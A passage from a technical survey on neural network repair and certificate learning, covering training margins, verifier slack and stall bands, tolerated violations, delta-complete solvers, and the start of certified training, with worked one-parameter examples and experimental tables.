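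Repair is different because it requires only g ≥ 0, and the best permitted network may have no margin. In the one-parameter example, suppose θ can be at most 1 and the verifier always returns x = 1. The search then fails for every positive ε, so halving ε continues forever, just as it would if there were no solution.

Running out of candidates shows that the task is impossible only if the learner can prove that none remain. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan used Z3, which can prove this because it is an exact solver for the linear constraints that the stored states place on the coefficients. Gradient training provides no such proof. When it fails to reach the margin, a suitable network may still exist, so a repair loop that gives up then has not shown that repair is impossible.

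Hsieh and colleagues prove that their loop terminates without requiring a margin at the stored points. They choose Lyapunov functions for which the valid parameters form a convex set, and the learner proposes a central point of the remaining set. Each real counterexample cuts through or past that point, so the remaining set cannot shrink too slowly. If no parameters satisfy the stored constraints, no Lyapunov function of the chosen form exists, because these constraints are no stricter than the original conditions.

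If the loop reaches its round limit instead, we can conclude only that the valid parameters contain no ball of a certain radius γ. With the experiments' limit of 40 rounds and three parameters in a cube with sides of length 1, the theorem excludes only balls with a radius of about 0.45 or more, and no ball with a radius above 0.5 fits in the cube anyway. Excluding a radius of 0.1 would take about 8,800 rounds. The limit did not matter in these experiments because no run used more than seven rounds.

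This method doesn't carry over directly to repair, because the set of neural network weights that satisfy a property is not generally convex.

### The margins used in practice

SpecRepair's margin is called the satisfaction constant, and Boetius and colleagues do not explain why they set it to 0.0001. When they repaired the linear models in database indexes with a quadratic program, they used 0.01 to guard against rounding errors. The solution of such a program often lies exactly on a constraint, where a tiny error can make a correct model incorrect.

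For the database models, g is measured in positions, so a margin of 0.01 reduces the permitted error from 100 positions to 99.99. The datasets contain 190,000 keys, and 32-bit floating-point numbers of that size are 1/64 apart, so rounding a position can change it by up to about 0.008. A margin of 0.01 is just large enough to cover one such error.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan chose their margins by hand for each benchmark. The margins for the condition that the certificate must decrease ranged from 0.0001 to 10.

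These values are not directly comparable because they depend on the scale of g. Multiplying g by 10 leaves the property unchanged but multiplies L by 10, so the margin must grow tenfold to have the same effect. The bound depends only on the ratio L/ε.

With five inputs, L = 10 and a margin of 0.0001, the bound allows about 10²⁵ rounds, so it cannot explain why repair ended in practice. To guarantee an end within 1,000 rounds, the margin would have to be larger than 3.3, a third of the most that g could vary over the whole region. Few networks could meet that margin and still do their job. The experiments more likely ended quickly because correcting the network at one point also corrects it over a much wider area than the Lipschitz argument guarantees.

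## How large must the margin be when the verifier over-approximates?

The margin must be at least as large as the verifier's slack on the network that retraining produces, but it must be set before that network exists. If the slack is the same for every network, a fixed margin equal to that slack is enough. In the one-parameter example, where g(θ, x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, a constant slack of 0.1 requires a margin of 0.1. With SpecRepair's margin of 0.0001, that loop would stall.

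Usually the slack depends on the network, and a larger margin can produce a network with more slack. Preciado studied this problem in November 2026 for loops that learn contraction metrics. We flip the sign of the paper's inequalities here so that g ≥ 0 means the condition holds.

### A verifier that checks a grid

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the verifier evaluates g at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. Every input is within 0.05 of one of these points. If g never changes faster than 2 per unit of distance, its value at any input is at most 0.1 below its value at the nearest point. So if g is at least 0.1 at all eleven points, the verifier has proved that g ≥ 0 for every x between 0 and 1.

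Let τ be the largest distance from any input to its nearest grid point, and let L be a proved limit on how fast g can change. The verifier accepts the network if g is at least Lτ at every grid point. We call Lτ the requirement. The verifier's proved lower bound on g is the lowest grid value minus Lτ, so its slack is at most Lτ. A correct network always passes if the true minimum of g is at least Lτ, but may fail if that minimum is between 0 and Lτ.

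The proof is valid only if L is an upper limit on the steepness. Preciado computes L from the coefficients of the polynomials involved, which gives a safe value that can be much larger than the true steepness. Since L depends on θ, the verifier recomputes it every round.

### The stall band

Suppose the requirement is 0.1, but retraining uses a fixed margin of 0.05, penalising each stored point by max(0, 0.05 − g). Take a network where g is at least 0.05 everywhere and its lowest value on the grid is 0.07. The network is correct, but the verifier rejects it because 0.07 is less than 0.1. No input in the region produces any loss, so it makes no difference which points the loop stores.

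When the training margin is smaller than the requirement, Preciado calls the range between them the stall band. The loop gets stuck in this band just as it gets stuck on a false counterexample when there is no margin, so a margin that is too small only changes where the loop stalls.

### Resetting the margin after each rejection

The obvious remedy is to raise the margin above the requirement. Preciado's loop does this after each rejection by setting the next margin to the larger of 1.3 times the current Lτ and a base value of 0.05. The paper calls this coupling. It removes the stall band for the network the verifier just rejected, but retraining then produces a different network with a different L.

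The one-parameter example shows both possible outcomes. Suppose the verifier's slack is cθ, so larger parameters are harder to verify. The verifier accepts θ if θ − 1 ≥ cθ. Training starts at θ = 1 and sets each new margin to 1.3 times the current slack, with no base value.

| Check | θ for c = 0.5 | Slack | Proved bound | θ for c = 1.1 | Slack | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
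| 2 | 1.65 | 0.83 | −0.18 | 2.43 | 2.67 | −1.24 |
| 3 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.04 | 4.47 | 4.92 | −1.45 |

The third check succeeds for c = 0.5, but for c = 1.1, θ grows forever and the proved bound gets worse each time. No choice of margin would help, because the slack is larger than θ and the verifier cannot accept any θ that meets the property.

The factor must be greater than 1. If each new margin only equalled the current slack, θ for c = 0.5 would go 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2 without reaching it. With a factor of 1.3, the new network passes if its slack is at most 1.3 times the old network's. For c = 0.5, the slack grew by 65% in the first retraining and by 26% in the second, so only the second produced a proof. For c = 1.1, the slack grows by more than 43% every time, so no retraining produces a proof.

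With a contraction metric, training can meet a larger margin just by scaling up the metric, which brings a proof no closer because g and L grow by the same factor. Suppose the lowest value of g is 0.05, at a grid point, and the requirement is 0.1. The next margin is 0.13, and training can meet it by multiplying the metric by 2.6. The requirement then rises to 0.26 and the next margin to 0.338, so this can continue forever.

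Preciado prevents this by dividing g by the sum of the metric's diagonal entries, which makes it independent of scale. The requirement can still grow if training changes the metric's shape and makes g steeper. A larger g helps only if it raises the ratio of g to L. A loop could also train on the verifier's bound itself, which a later section covers.

### Conditions that guarantee an end

An earlier section mentioned Preciado's proof that a loop with a fixed grid must end. It needs all of these assumptions:

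1. One number, L̄, is at least as large as L for every network that training may return.
2. The training margin ε is fixed and at least L̄τ.
3. Some permitted network satisfies g ≥ ε at every point the loop could ever store.
4. Training always finds a network that satisfies g ≥ ε at all the points stored so far.
5. Whenever the verifier rejects a network, it returns a grid point where g really is below Lτ.

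Under these assumptions, a stored grid point can never fail again, which limits the number of rounds to the number of grid points.

The assumptions are hard to meet together. Bounding the parameters gives a finite L̄, but the margin L̄τ may then be larger than any permitted network can achieve. Gradient training doesn't guarantee the fourth assumption. Rounding can break the fifth, because a verifier that can't settle a close comparison may return a point the loop has already stored. For a loop that resets its margin, Preciado also requires that L grow by no more than the coupling factor in any round and that every new margin be achievable.

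The bound on the number of rounds is also very large. It is about four million for a grid with 2,001 points along each of two axes.

### A coarse grid and a fine grid

Preciado tested the loop on a two-dimensional polynomial system, with both coordinates between −2 and 2. The metric had nine parameters and had to prove that neighbouring paths approach each other at a rate of 0.4. A metric with a rate of 1 was known to exist.

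Each setting had 20 runs with different random seeds. Each run started with 500 sample points. After each rejection, it stored up to 60 of the worst grid points, with five perturbed copies of each, and trained for at most 500 gradient steps. It stopped if it had no proof after 12 retraining rounds. Preciado counts a run without a proof as diverged if L rose to more than 100 times its starting value, and otherwise as stalled.

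The last row of the table comes from a separate experiment on the same system, in which a small neural network defines the metric.

| Metric | Points per axis | Margin | Proved | Stalled | Diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine parameters | 121 | Fixed at 0.05 | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Nine parameters | 121 | Coupled | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Nine parameters | 2,001 | Fixed at 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine parameters | 2,001 | Coupled | 19 | 0 | 1 |
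| Neural network | 8,001 | Coupled | 13 | 0 | 7 |

On the coarse grid, runs that stalled with the fixed margin diverged with the coupled margin, and L grew by a factor of up to 9.9 million. The training times are consistent with this. The median retraining round took about 0.003 seconds with the fixed margin, which left almost nothing to train on, and about one second with the coupled margin.

On the fine grid, the coupled loop needed a median of two retraining rounds, but the fixed margin of 0.05 did at least as well because it was already large enough. For the 19 metrics that passed with coupling, the required margin Lτ was between 0.005 and 0.038. On the coarse grid, τ is about 17 times larger, so the same metrics would have required margins between 0.09 and 0.63.

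Coupling had no advantage in two more comparisons. When Preciado repeated the fine-grid test without dividing by the diagonal sum, the fixed and coupled loops both succeeded in all 20 runs. The coupled margin never rose above its base value, so the two loops were identical. For a damped pendulum, the fixed loop succeeded in all 20 runs and the coupled loop in 19. These results support coupling as a response to one particular kind of stall, but they don't show that it improves a loop whose verifier is already precise enough.

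On the coarse grid, all 20 coupled runs still diverged when Preciado kept the parameters within a fixed distance of zero. L stays finite under such a limit, but can grow far beyond 100 times its starting value.

A proof was still possible with the coarse grid. Preciado gives a constant metric that weights squared differences in the first coordinate 12 times as heavily as those in the second, and proves by hand that it works. This metric belongs to the family that the nine-parameter loop searches. Before division by the diagonal sum, its lowest value of g is about 0.08 and the paper's formula for L gives a coarse-grid requirement of about 0.07, so the metric would pass. If the weight is 30 instead of 12, the lowest value rises to about 0.75 and the requirement stays the same. Training could therefore have found a metric with a much better ratio of g to L, but it moved towards steeper ones.

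The neural metric was a network with one hidden layer of six units. Its successful runs needed a median of one retraining round, but they used a grid of 64 million points. Only one of the 13 metrics that passed would also have passed on the grid with 2,001 points per axis. The median L was 413, compared with 8.6 for the nine-parameter metrics. The networks may have been steeper, the interval bounds on them may have been looser, or both. The starting points and training settings also differed, so the experiment doesn't separate these causes. The experiment also doesn't show that the task needed a neural network, since a constant metric already solves the problem.

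### Refining the grid and keeping the network

Preciado kept the grid fixed within each run to isolate the effect of training, but suggests that in practice a loop could refine the grid before retraining.

To test this, Preciado checked three metrics on successively finer grids without retraining them. They passed at 481, 961 and 1,921 points per axis, on the third, fourth and fifth checks respectively. This shows that a correct metric can fail several times and then pass unchanged. However, these three were likely to pass eventually because they had already passed on the fine grid, and Preciado did not report the same test for the 19 metrics that stalled.

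A test on a power-system model is less selective. The verifier splits the region into boxes where necessary instead of using a uniform grid. With a limit of 8,191 boxes per check, none of 20 runs on a medium-sized region ended in a proof, even after 2,000 gradient steps. Preciado then raised the limit to 65,535 boxes and rechecked the final networks without changing them. Two passed, so those two networks were already correct when the verifier failed to prove it under the smaller limit. Most of the other 18 also used up the larger limit.

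In two dimensions, refining the grid to 2,001 points per axis only raised the time for a check from a tenth of a second to about half a second. But the number of points needed grows quickly with dimension. If the ratio of g to L stayed at the median measured in the experiment, Preciado estimates that a proof would need about 250,000 grid points in two dimensions, 2.4 × 10¹¹ in four and 4.1 × 10¹⁷ in six.

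Splitting only where the bound is too loose can save much of this work. For the three metrics above, the box-based verifier needed 47 to 121 boxes and about a tenth of a second or less, while the grid check took about three seconds. The two methods prove slightly different statements, so the times are only roughly comparable. A loop that uses a box-based verifier can still stall. On a three-dimensional system, 11 of 20 runs ended in a proof. In the other nine, the verifier reached its box limit, and retraining had zero loss and left the parameters unchanged. The loop detected this and stopped.

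### How loops for stochastic systems choose

Chatterjee, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić developed similar loops for systems with random disturbances. The certificate is a neural network V that assigns a number to each state. Outside a target region, V must fall on average with every step, so g is its current value minus its expected value one step later. The verifier again requires g to exceed τK at every grid point, where K combines limits on the steepness of the certificate, the controller and the system.

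The earlier version, presented in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021), uses a fixed grid whose spacing the user chooses. Training uses the same margin, τK, that the verifier requires, and a separate penalty is meant to keep the certificate from becoming too steep. The loop succeeded on two benchmarks, after four rounds on one and two on the other. If it reaches its time limit, it returns "Unknown".

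The next version, in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022) by Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, applies both remedies after every failed check, retraining the networks and refining the grid. The one-parameter example shows why this can work when neither step would work alone. At θ = 1, the true minimum of g is 0, so refinement alone cannot complete the proof while any slack remains. Retraining alone cannot complete it with c = 1.1. But if the loop retrains to θ = 2.43 and also halves the grid spacing, c falls to 0.55 and the slack is 1.34. The next check succeeds because the true minimum, 1.43, is larger than the slack.

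Doing both every time can waste effort, since a finer grid can't repair a controller that really fails. Žikelić and colleagues tested their loop on controllers that had received little training. When they kept the controller fixed and trained only the certificate, the loop reached its time limit on all three systems after seven to ten rounds, despite repeated refinement. When they let the controller change too, the loop succeeded on two of the systems, after three and four rounds. The failed runs don't show whether the original controllers were unsafe or only hard to certify.

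In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) use a verifier that checks, for each failing grid point, whether a finer grid could fix the failure there. It refines only the points where it could.

The value of g at the point can be used to tell a real violation from one caused by coarse spacing. If g is below 0, the violation is real and the loop must retrain. If g is 0.02 and the requirement is 0.1, reducing the spacing to slightly less than a fifth of its current size would be enough at that point. For a stochastic system, the verifier can only bound the expected value in g, so it may still report a real violation when the bound is just loose.

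Sometimes the property itself requires a large margin. To prove that a system reaches its target safely with probability at least ρ, V must be at most 1 at the initial states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) at the unsafe states. The closer ρ is to 1, the steeper V must be. Badings and colleagues replace these conditions with logarithmic versions, which reduces how steep V must be. The table assumes that the nearest initial and unsafe states are one unit apart.

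| Required probability | Minimum steepness of V | With logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.9999% | 999,999 | 13.8 |

In the last row, the original conditions would need an extremely fine grid, and retraining cannot avoid this. At an initial state outside the target, V is at most 1 and its expected next value cannot be negative, so g is at most 1. The requirement must therefore be less than 1, which in the verifier of Žikelić and colleagues means a grid spacing of about a millionth of a unit or less. The logarithmic conditions require a stronger average decrease, but Badings and colleagues found that the benefit outweighed this drawback, and their loop proved probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

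### What a proved margin adds to the guarantee

A verifier may prove more than the property requires. If it shows that g is at least η everywhere, for some η above 0, we call η the proved margin. Unlike a training margin, it covers every input. For a database index with a permitted error of 100 positions, a proved margin of 2 means that no error exceeds 98. Inserting two records moves each existing record by at most two positions, so the old predictions for the existing records are still within the limit.

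For contraction metrics, Preciado shows that a proved margin implies a faster rate of approach. If the required rate is λ and b is an upper bound on the metric's largest eigenvalue, paths approach each other at a rate of at least

λ + η/(2b),

where η refers to g before dividing by the diagonal sum. The gains were small on the polynomial system. In one run, η was 0.0187 and b was 5.93, which raised the guaranteed rate from 0.4 to 0.4016. For the pendulum, the median rate rose from 0.2 to 0.22.

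In stochastic systems, a larger proved margin gives a tighter bound on the expected time to reach the target. Lechner and colleagues prove that if V falls by at least η on average in every step, the expected time is at most the starting value of V divided by η. If V starts at 1, a margin of 0.01 guarantees an average of at most 100 steps, and a margin of 0.02 guarantees at most 50.

A proved margin can also cover errors in the model of the system. Suppose the true equations differ from the model by at most δ₀, and the derivatives of that difference are at most δ₁. Preciado proves that the metric still works for the true system if

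η > μδ₀ + 2bδ₁,

where μ is a limit on how fast the metric varies from place to place. The same proved margin cannot pay for both benefits in full, because only what remains after the model error can increase the rate.

Preciado tested this by fitting a model to 12 simulated paths and learning a metric for the fitted model. The proved margin was 0.005, and the model error used up about 0.0047 of it, mostly through the derivative term, so the guarantee still held for the true system, but narrowly. The model matched its training data almost perfectly, but those data were approximate derivatives, so its error across the region was not zero. Preciado could bound that error only because the true equations were known.

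## What is gained and lost by tolerating small violations?

A violation tolerance can end a loop that would otherwise stall or run forever, but the loop then proves a weaker property. With a tolerance of ε, the verifier ignores violations of at most ε and accepts the network once it has proved g ≥ −ε for every input. We call such a network ε-feasible. It may still violate the original property, g ≥ 0, but by at most ε.

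### A tolerance compared with a training margin

In the one-parameter example, g(θ, x) = θ − x for x between 0 and 1, and the best correct answer is θ = 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, an exact verifier returns x as a counterexample only if x is more than 0.1 above θ. Retraining then sets θ to x, so every counterexample raises θ by more than 0.1. The loop ends once θ reaches 0.9, after at most nine counterexamples.

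A loop that tolerates small violations can end with a correct or an incorrect network, depending on which counterexamples the verifier returns. If the last counterexample is x = 0.9, the loop ends at θ = 0.9, and the network violates the property at every input above 0.9. If the verifier returns x = 1 in the first round, the loop ends at θ = 1 with a correct network.

A training margin of the same size has the opposite effect on θ:

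| | Training margin of 0.1 | Violation tolerance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Required at stored points | g ≥ 0.1 | g ≥ 0 |
| Proved for all inputs | g ≥ 0 | g ≥ −0.1 |
| Most counterexamples possible | 10 | 9 |
| Final θ | 1 to 1.1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| If θ can be at most 1.05 | The loop may fail | The loop succeeds |

The margin makes J somewhat worse, while the tolerance weakens the property. If retraining is exact, J with a tolerance is never worse than it is for the best correct network, because that network satisfies every stored constraint. For the same reason, the loop cannot run out of candidates when a correct network exists.

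A tolerance keeps counterexamples apart just as a margin does, so the earlier bound on the number of rounds still holds. In the example with g(θ, x) = |x − θ| + 1 − θ, where θ kept halving its distance to 1, a tolerance of 0.1 ends the loop at θ = 1.0625, with the network still violating the property by 0.0625 at x = θ. A margin of 0.1 produced a correct network in the same number of retraining rounds. A tolerance of 0.1, like a margin, doesn't help in the example with an unbounded region, where every violation has size 1.

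A tolerance at least as large as the verifier's slack also removes the stall that the slack causes, because every correct network then passes. At θ = 1, a verifier with a slack of 0.1 can prove only g ≥ −0.1, which is now enough to pass. The user still learns only that no violation exceeds 0.1, even though this network has none.

### Solvers with a one-sided error

The δ-complete solvers described earlier have a tolerance built in. *δ-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (Gao, Avigad and Clarke, 2012) introduced δ-complete solving because no algorithm can always decide whether a formula has an exact solution if the formula may contain the sine function. With a positive δ and bounded variables, an algorithm can always answer either "no solution" or "δ-satisfiable".

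When the solver looks for an input with g < 0, relaxed to g ≤ δ, the correct answer depends on m, the true minimum of g:

| True minimum of g | Answers the solver may give |
|---|---|
| Above δ | "No solution" |
| From 0 to δ | Either |
| Below 0 | "δ-satisfiable" |

A "no solution" answer therefore proves the original property, with no tolerance. A "δ-satisfiable" answer may be a false alarm, so the solver can reject a network that satisfies the property, but it never accepts one that violates it.

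The proof that such solvers exist uses a grid fine enough that g changes by less than δ/4 between any input and some nearby grid point. The solver computes g at each grid point to within δ/8. If some computed value is at most δ/2, the true value there is below δ, so the solver can answer "δ-satisfiable" for the single inequality here. Otherwise g is above 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore above δ/8 everywhere, so no violation exists. Without the gap between 0 and δ, the solver could never decide if a value stayed close to 0 at every precision.

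Gao and colleagues argue that even a false alarm is informative, because a system that a tiny numerical change would make unsafe can hardly count as safe in practice. This is reasonable for a physical system whose equations are approximate. It is less persuasive for a repaired network, because repair tends to leave m at exactly 0, and the property may already include a safety allowance. For monotonicity over pairs of inputs, a false alarm is uninformative, because comparing an input with itself gives g = 0 for every network.

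### Controlling the error on both sides

A repair loop needs its solver to report real counterexamples as well as give safe answers, because a false alarm gives retraining nothing to fix. *Delta-Decision Procedures for Exists-Forall Problems over the Reals* (Kong, Solar-Lezama and Gao, 2018) describes a way to make every reported counterexample real. The algorithm searches for parameters θ that satisfy a property at every x. It keeps boxes of possible parameter values, uses counterexamples to cut away parts of them, and splits the boxes that remain.

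In this algorithm, false counterexamples can lead to a wrong final answer, which is worse than a stall. A false counterexample rules out no values of θ, so the algorithm keeps splitting. Once a box is small enough, the algorithm accepts it, even if no θ in the box comes within δ of satisfying the property.

The remedy, called double-sided error control, uses three numbers, ε, δ′ and δ. The algorithm strengthens the query from finding an input with g < 0 to finding one with g ≤ −ε, and solves it to precision δ′. The final answer may relax the property by δ. Each of the solver's two answers gives one condition on these numbers.

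1. If the solver returns a point, the relaxed query guarantees only that g ≤ −ε + δ′ there. This is a real violation if −ε + δ′ < 0, so δ′ must be less than ε.
2. If the solver finds that the query has no solution, then g > −ε at every input. The algorithm wants to conclude that g ≥ −δ, so ε must not exceed δ. Kong and colleagues require ε < δ.

Together, the conditions require 0 < δ′ < ε < δ. The experiments used ε = 0.99δ and δ′ = 0.98δ, so δ = 0.1 gives ε = 0.099 and δ′ = 0.098. In the one-parameter example, the solver must then accept any θ above 0.999 and reject any θ up to 0.901. Between those values, it may do either, but if it rejects θ, it returns a point where the violation is at least 0.001.

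A repair loop that used these settings could still be slow. Each counterexample raises θ by at least 0.001, so the loop could need 1,000 of them, compared with nine for an exact verifier with a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing δ′ to 0.05 lowers the maximum to 20, but each query then needs a more precise solution. Kong and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need this gap to terminate, because it also splits boxes. It uses a fast local search to push each counterexample further from the boundary, which makes the violation larger. In their results table, this saved time on 21 of 24 optimisation problems, including one that ran about 250 times as fast.

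"No solution" is an exact answer at both levels, but its meaning differs. When the solver checks one network, it means that the original property holds. When the whole algorithm searches for a network, it means that no permitted parameters satisfy the property. Success is a weaker result, because it shows only that the property relaxed by δ can be satisfied. Double-sided error control prevents false counterexamples, but it allows an accepted network to have real violations of up to ε.

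### When the search only estimates the worst violation

The guarantees so far rely on a proof that covers every input, but some loops stop when the largest violation found is small. *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, by Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), studies such a loop for engineering designs that must work under every variation of their parameters. Each round improves the design and then searches for the worst variation. The loop stops when the worst violation is at most a chosen tolerance.

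If the search for violations is exact, the final design is ε-feasible, meaning that it violates no constraint by more than the tolerance ε. An approximate search can underestimate the worst violation but never overestimate it, so the loop may stop too early. In the one-parameter example, suppose a falsifier searches only inputs up to 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the loop can stop at θ = 0.4, where the true worst violation is 0.6. Mutapcic and Boyd accept that when the search is approximate, nobody can determine for certain whether the design satisfies the constraints.

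They show what this means for a system of two masses connected by springs. Six physical parameters could each vary within a range, and the search tested only the 64 combinations of extreme values. They then ran local searches and tried random combinations, and found nothing worse. They think the 64 combinations very likely include the worst case, but this evidence, like a falsifier's, doesn't prove a bound on the violation.

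A bound on the search error restores a guarantee. Oustry and Cerulli (2023), in *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles*, assume that the search always finds at least a fraction 1 − r of the worst violation. If the loop stops when the violation it finds is at most ε, the true worst violation is at most

ε / (1 − r).

With ε = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.2. The one-parameter loop could stop at θ = 0.8, after the search finds a violation of 0.1 at x = 0.9 and misses the violation of 0.2 at x = 1.

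With a tolerance of 0, the formula gives 0, so a loop that stops has satisfied the original property. This is because a search that always finds a violation at least half as large as the worst one will find a violation whenever one exists. But the loop may never stop, as an earlier section showed with the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8. Oustry and Cerulli likewise find that their basic loop satisfies all the constraints only in the limit.

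Their assumption is strong because it also requires the search to return a bound on the worst violation that is accurate to the same relative error. When the true minimum of g is 0, the bound must therefore be exactly 0. A verifier with a fixed slack does not meet this condition, and a falsifier provides no such bound. A repair loop can avoid the assumption by accepting a network only when the verifier's lower bound L on g is at least −ε, because the true minimum cannot be below L, however poor the search for counterexamples was.

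Oustry and Cerulli also give a method that uses these bounds to construct solutions with no violation, so its tolerances affect only the solution's quality. The method requires constraints that are linear in the unknown parameters and quadratic in the inputs, which rules out most neural networks.

### Tightening the property first

A loop that tolerates violations of up to ε can still guarantee the original property, g ≥ 0, by checking the tightened property g ≥ ε. A network that misses the tightened property by at most ε still satisfies the original. With an exact verifier, this is the same as using a training margin of ε.

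This also explains why a margin can make a δ-complete solver's false counterexamples useful. Suppose the solver looks for g < 0 with δ = 0.06, and retraining requires g ≥ 0.1. Any point the solver returns has g ≤ 0.06, so the network fails the training requirement there even if it satisfies the property. In the one-parameter example, retraining must then raise θ by at least 0.04. The loop ends only when the solver proves the original property, that g ≥ 0 everywhere.

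Ravanbakhsh uses this remedy and proves termination with the earlier argument about the distance between candidates. The proof assumes that every reported point is a real violation, so the guaranteed distance is proportional to the margin. For a false counterexample, the guaranteed distance is proportional only to the margin minus δ. The argument still proves termination, but a margin barely above δ could allow a very large number of rounds.

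Two examples from Kong and colleagues show the effect of tightening. In both, the solver searches for a Lyapunov function, which must be positive and decrease over time. For a pendulum, the formula requires a value above 0.5 and a rate of change below −0.5. With δ = 0.05, the answer guarantees a value of at least 0.45 and a rate of change of at most −0.45, so both original conditions hold throughout the region searched. For a damped oscillator whose stiffness varies over time, the formula sets both thresholds to 0, so the answer allows either condition to fail by up to 0.05. Differentiating the function the solver found shows that it satisfies both conditions over the region and times searched, but the solver's answer alone does not establish this.

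Tightening the requirement, like adding a training margin, works only if some permitted network can meet the stricter version. The loop could try a smaller ε, but it would then need a more precise solver, because δ must stay below the margin.

*Approximate solutions of convex semi-infinite optimization problems in finitely many iterations* (Schmid and Poursanidis, 2021) proves that tightening is reliable for convex problems in which some solution satisfies every constraint with room to spare. The search for violations can be inexact, provided its error has a known limit that shrinks each round. The loop accepts a solution only when the lowest value of g it finds is at least that limit, so the final solution satisfies the original constraints.

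They also bound how much a margin of ε raises J. If some solution has a margin of ε* everywhere, then moving a fraction ε/ε* of the way from the best solution towards it gives a margin of at least ε. In the one-parameter example, if θ can be as large as 2, then θ = 2 has a margin of 1. Moving a tenth of the way from θ = 1 to θ = 2 gives θ = 1.1, which has a margin of 0.1 and raises J by 0.1. The increase in J shrinks to 0 as ε does.

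Without convexity, tightening a constraint even slightly can make the best achievable objective much worse. Schmid and Poursanidis give an example in which θ lies between −2 and 2 and the objective to minimize is J = |θ − 2|. With the sign convention used here, g = 1 − θ² when θ is between −1 and 1, and g = 0 elsewhere. Every permitted θ satisfies g ≥ 0, so the best solution is θ = 2, with J = 0. But requiring g ≥ ε for a positive ε, however small, forces θ to be strictly between −1 and 1, so J jumps to more than 1. Neural network repair is generally not convex in the weights, so a small ε does not guarantee a small increase in the objective.

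Another option is to correct the violation afterwards. Mutapcic and Boyd do this for convex problems by taking a weighted average of the final solution and one that has a known margin. Suppose the loop ends at θ = 0.9, with a violation of 0.1, and θ = 1.5 has a margin of 0.5. Giving the second value a weight of 1/6 produces θ = 1, which exactly satisfies the property.

A small violation can sometimes be removed by averaging the network's outputs with those of a second network that satisfies the property with room to spare, though averaging their weights generally doesn't work. Suppose one database index has errors of up to 101 positions where the limit is 100, and a second has errors of at most 50. If the second prediction gets a weight of 1/51 and the first gets the rest, the combined error is at most 100. Every lookup must then run both models. The method also works only for properties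 that averaging preserves, such as a limit on the error. If a property allows two different correct outputs, their average may be wrong.

### When is an ε-feasible network good enough?

How useful ε-feasibility is depends on what happens when a property is slightly violated. For the database index, a tolerance of one position lets errors reach 101 positions instead of 100. The database can still find every record by searching one more position in each direction, which takes slightly longer.

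In classification, a tiny violation can change the chosen class. Let g be the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If g = −0.001, the network chooses the wrong class, just as it would if g were −10. A proof that g ≥ −0.001 everywhere therefore doesn't rule out a wrong answer at any input.

A proof that violations stay within a tolerance can be meaningless if training can change the scale of the network's scores. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves every decision the same but makes every violation 1,000 times smaller. A network with violations of up to 10 then becomes 0.01-feasible while making the same mistakes. A tolerance is informative only if the units of g have a fixed meaning, as positions in a database do.

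Small violations can accumulate when the certificate is about a physical system. With a tolerance of 0.001, a Lyapunov function could increase by 0.001 at each step and rise by 1 over 1,000 steps, so it would not prove that the system settles down. If the condition requires a decrease of at least 0.002 per step, the same tolerance still guarantees a decrease of 0.001 per step.

### Monotonicity up to a small error

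A verifier that cannot prove exact monotonicity may be able to prove it within a tolerance. Suppose the output may fall by at most 0.01 when the input rises, so f(x′) − f(x) ≥ −0.01 whenever x ≤ x′. In the earlier interval check of f(t) = t with k cells, the bound fell short by 1/k, so 100 cells are enough with this tolerance.

The number of cells grows with the steepness of the network and the number of inputs. If f(t) = ct, where c is positive, the check needs about 100c cells. If a network has five inputs and needs cells of width 0.01 along every axis, the check would need 10¹⁰ cells, so bounding the two runs together may still be necessary.

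If the verifier checks all pairs of inputs, the guarantee holds no matter how far apart they are. In the credit example from the first section, taking on more debt could lower an applicant's computed risk by at most 0.01. This may be acceptable for a score that a person reviews, but it could change the decision for an applicant just above a fixed cutoff. If the verifier checks each risk factor separately, the errors can add up, so raising three factors at once could lower the computed risk by 0.03.

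When small violations are tolerated, checking only nearby pairs is much weaker than checking all pairs. Suppose the verifier compares inputs no more than 0.01 apart and allows the output to fall by 0.01. The function f(t) = −t passes, even though it decreases everywhere, because it falls by only the allowed 0.01 over each step of 0.01. Over the 100 such steps from t = 0 to t = 1, it falls by 1. With no tolerance, checking nearby pairs would be enough, because a function that never falls over any short step never falls over a long one.

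A tolerance on the slope avoids this problem because it limits the fall in proportion to the distance. If the slope is at least −0.01 everywhere on [0, 1], the output can fall by at most 0.01 over the whole interval. Schmid and Poursanidis express monotonicity as a condition on derivatives, which, unlike a condition on pairs, leaves room for a margin. If retraining aims for a slope of at least 0.01 and the verifier allows a shortfall of 0.01, the final function is fully monotone. The task must, however, allow the function to rise slightly where it would otherwise be flat.

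## Can networks be trained so that the verifier is able to certify them?

Small networks with few inputs can often be trained so that the verifier is able to certify them, if training uses the verifier's own lower bound as its loss. This is called certified training. It doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier must still prove that g ≥ 0 everywhere before the loop stops. However, it adds computing time and often reduces accuracy, and it cannot succeed with some verifiers because they are unable to certify any acceptable network.

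### Two losses

A loop that trains on counterexamples minimises the counterexample loss:

sum over stored points x of max(0, −g(θ, x)).

Certified training divides the region into boxes and minimises the bound loss:

sum over boxes B of max(0, −L(θ, B)),

where L(θ, B) is the lower bound on g that the verifier can prove for box B. Either loss can be combined with J.

When the verifier returns "unknown", g is at least 0 at every point tested, so the counterexample loss is 0 and has no gradient. The bound loss is still positive, because the proved bound is below 0 in at least one box. That bound equals the true minimum of g minus the slack, so training can improve it by raising the minimum or reducing the slack.

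The two-neuron example from the first section shows how slack can shrink while the function stays the same. Give both neurons the same adjustable output weight w, so that

g = 1/4 + w · max(0, x) − w · max(0, x).

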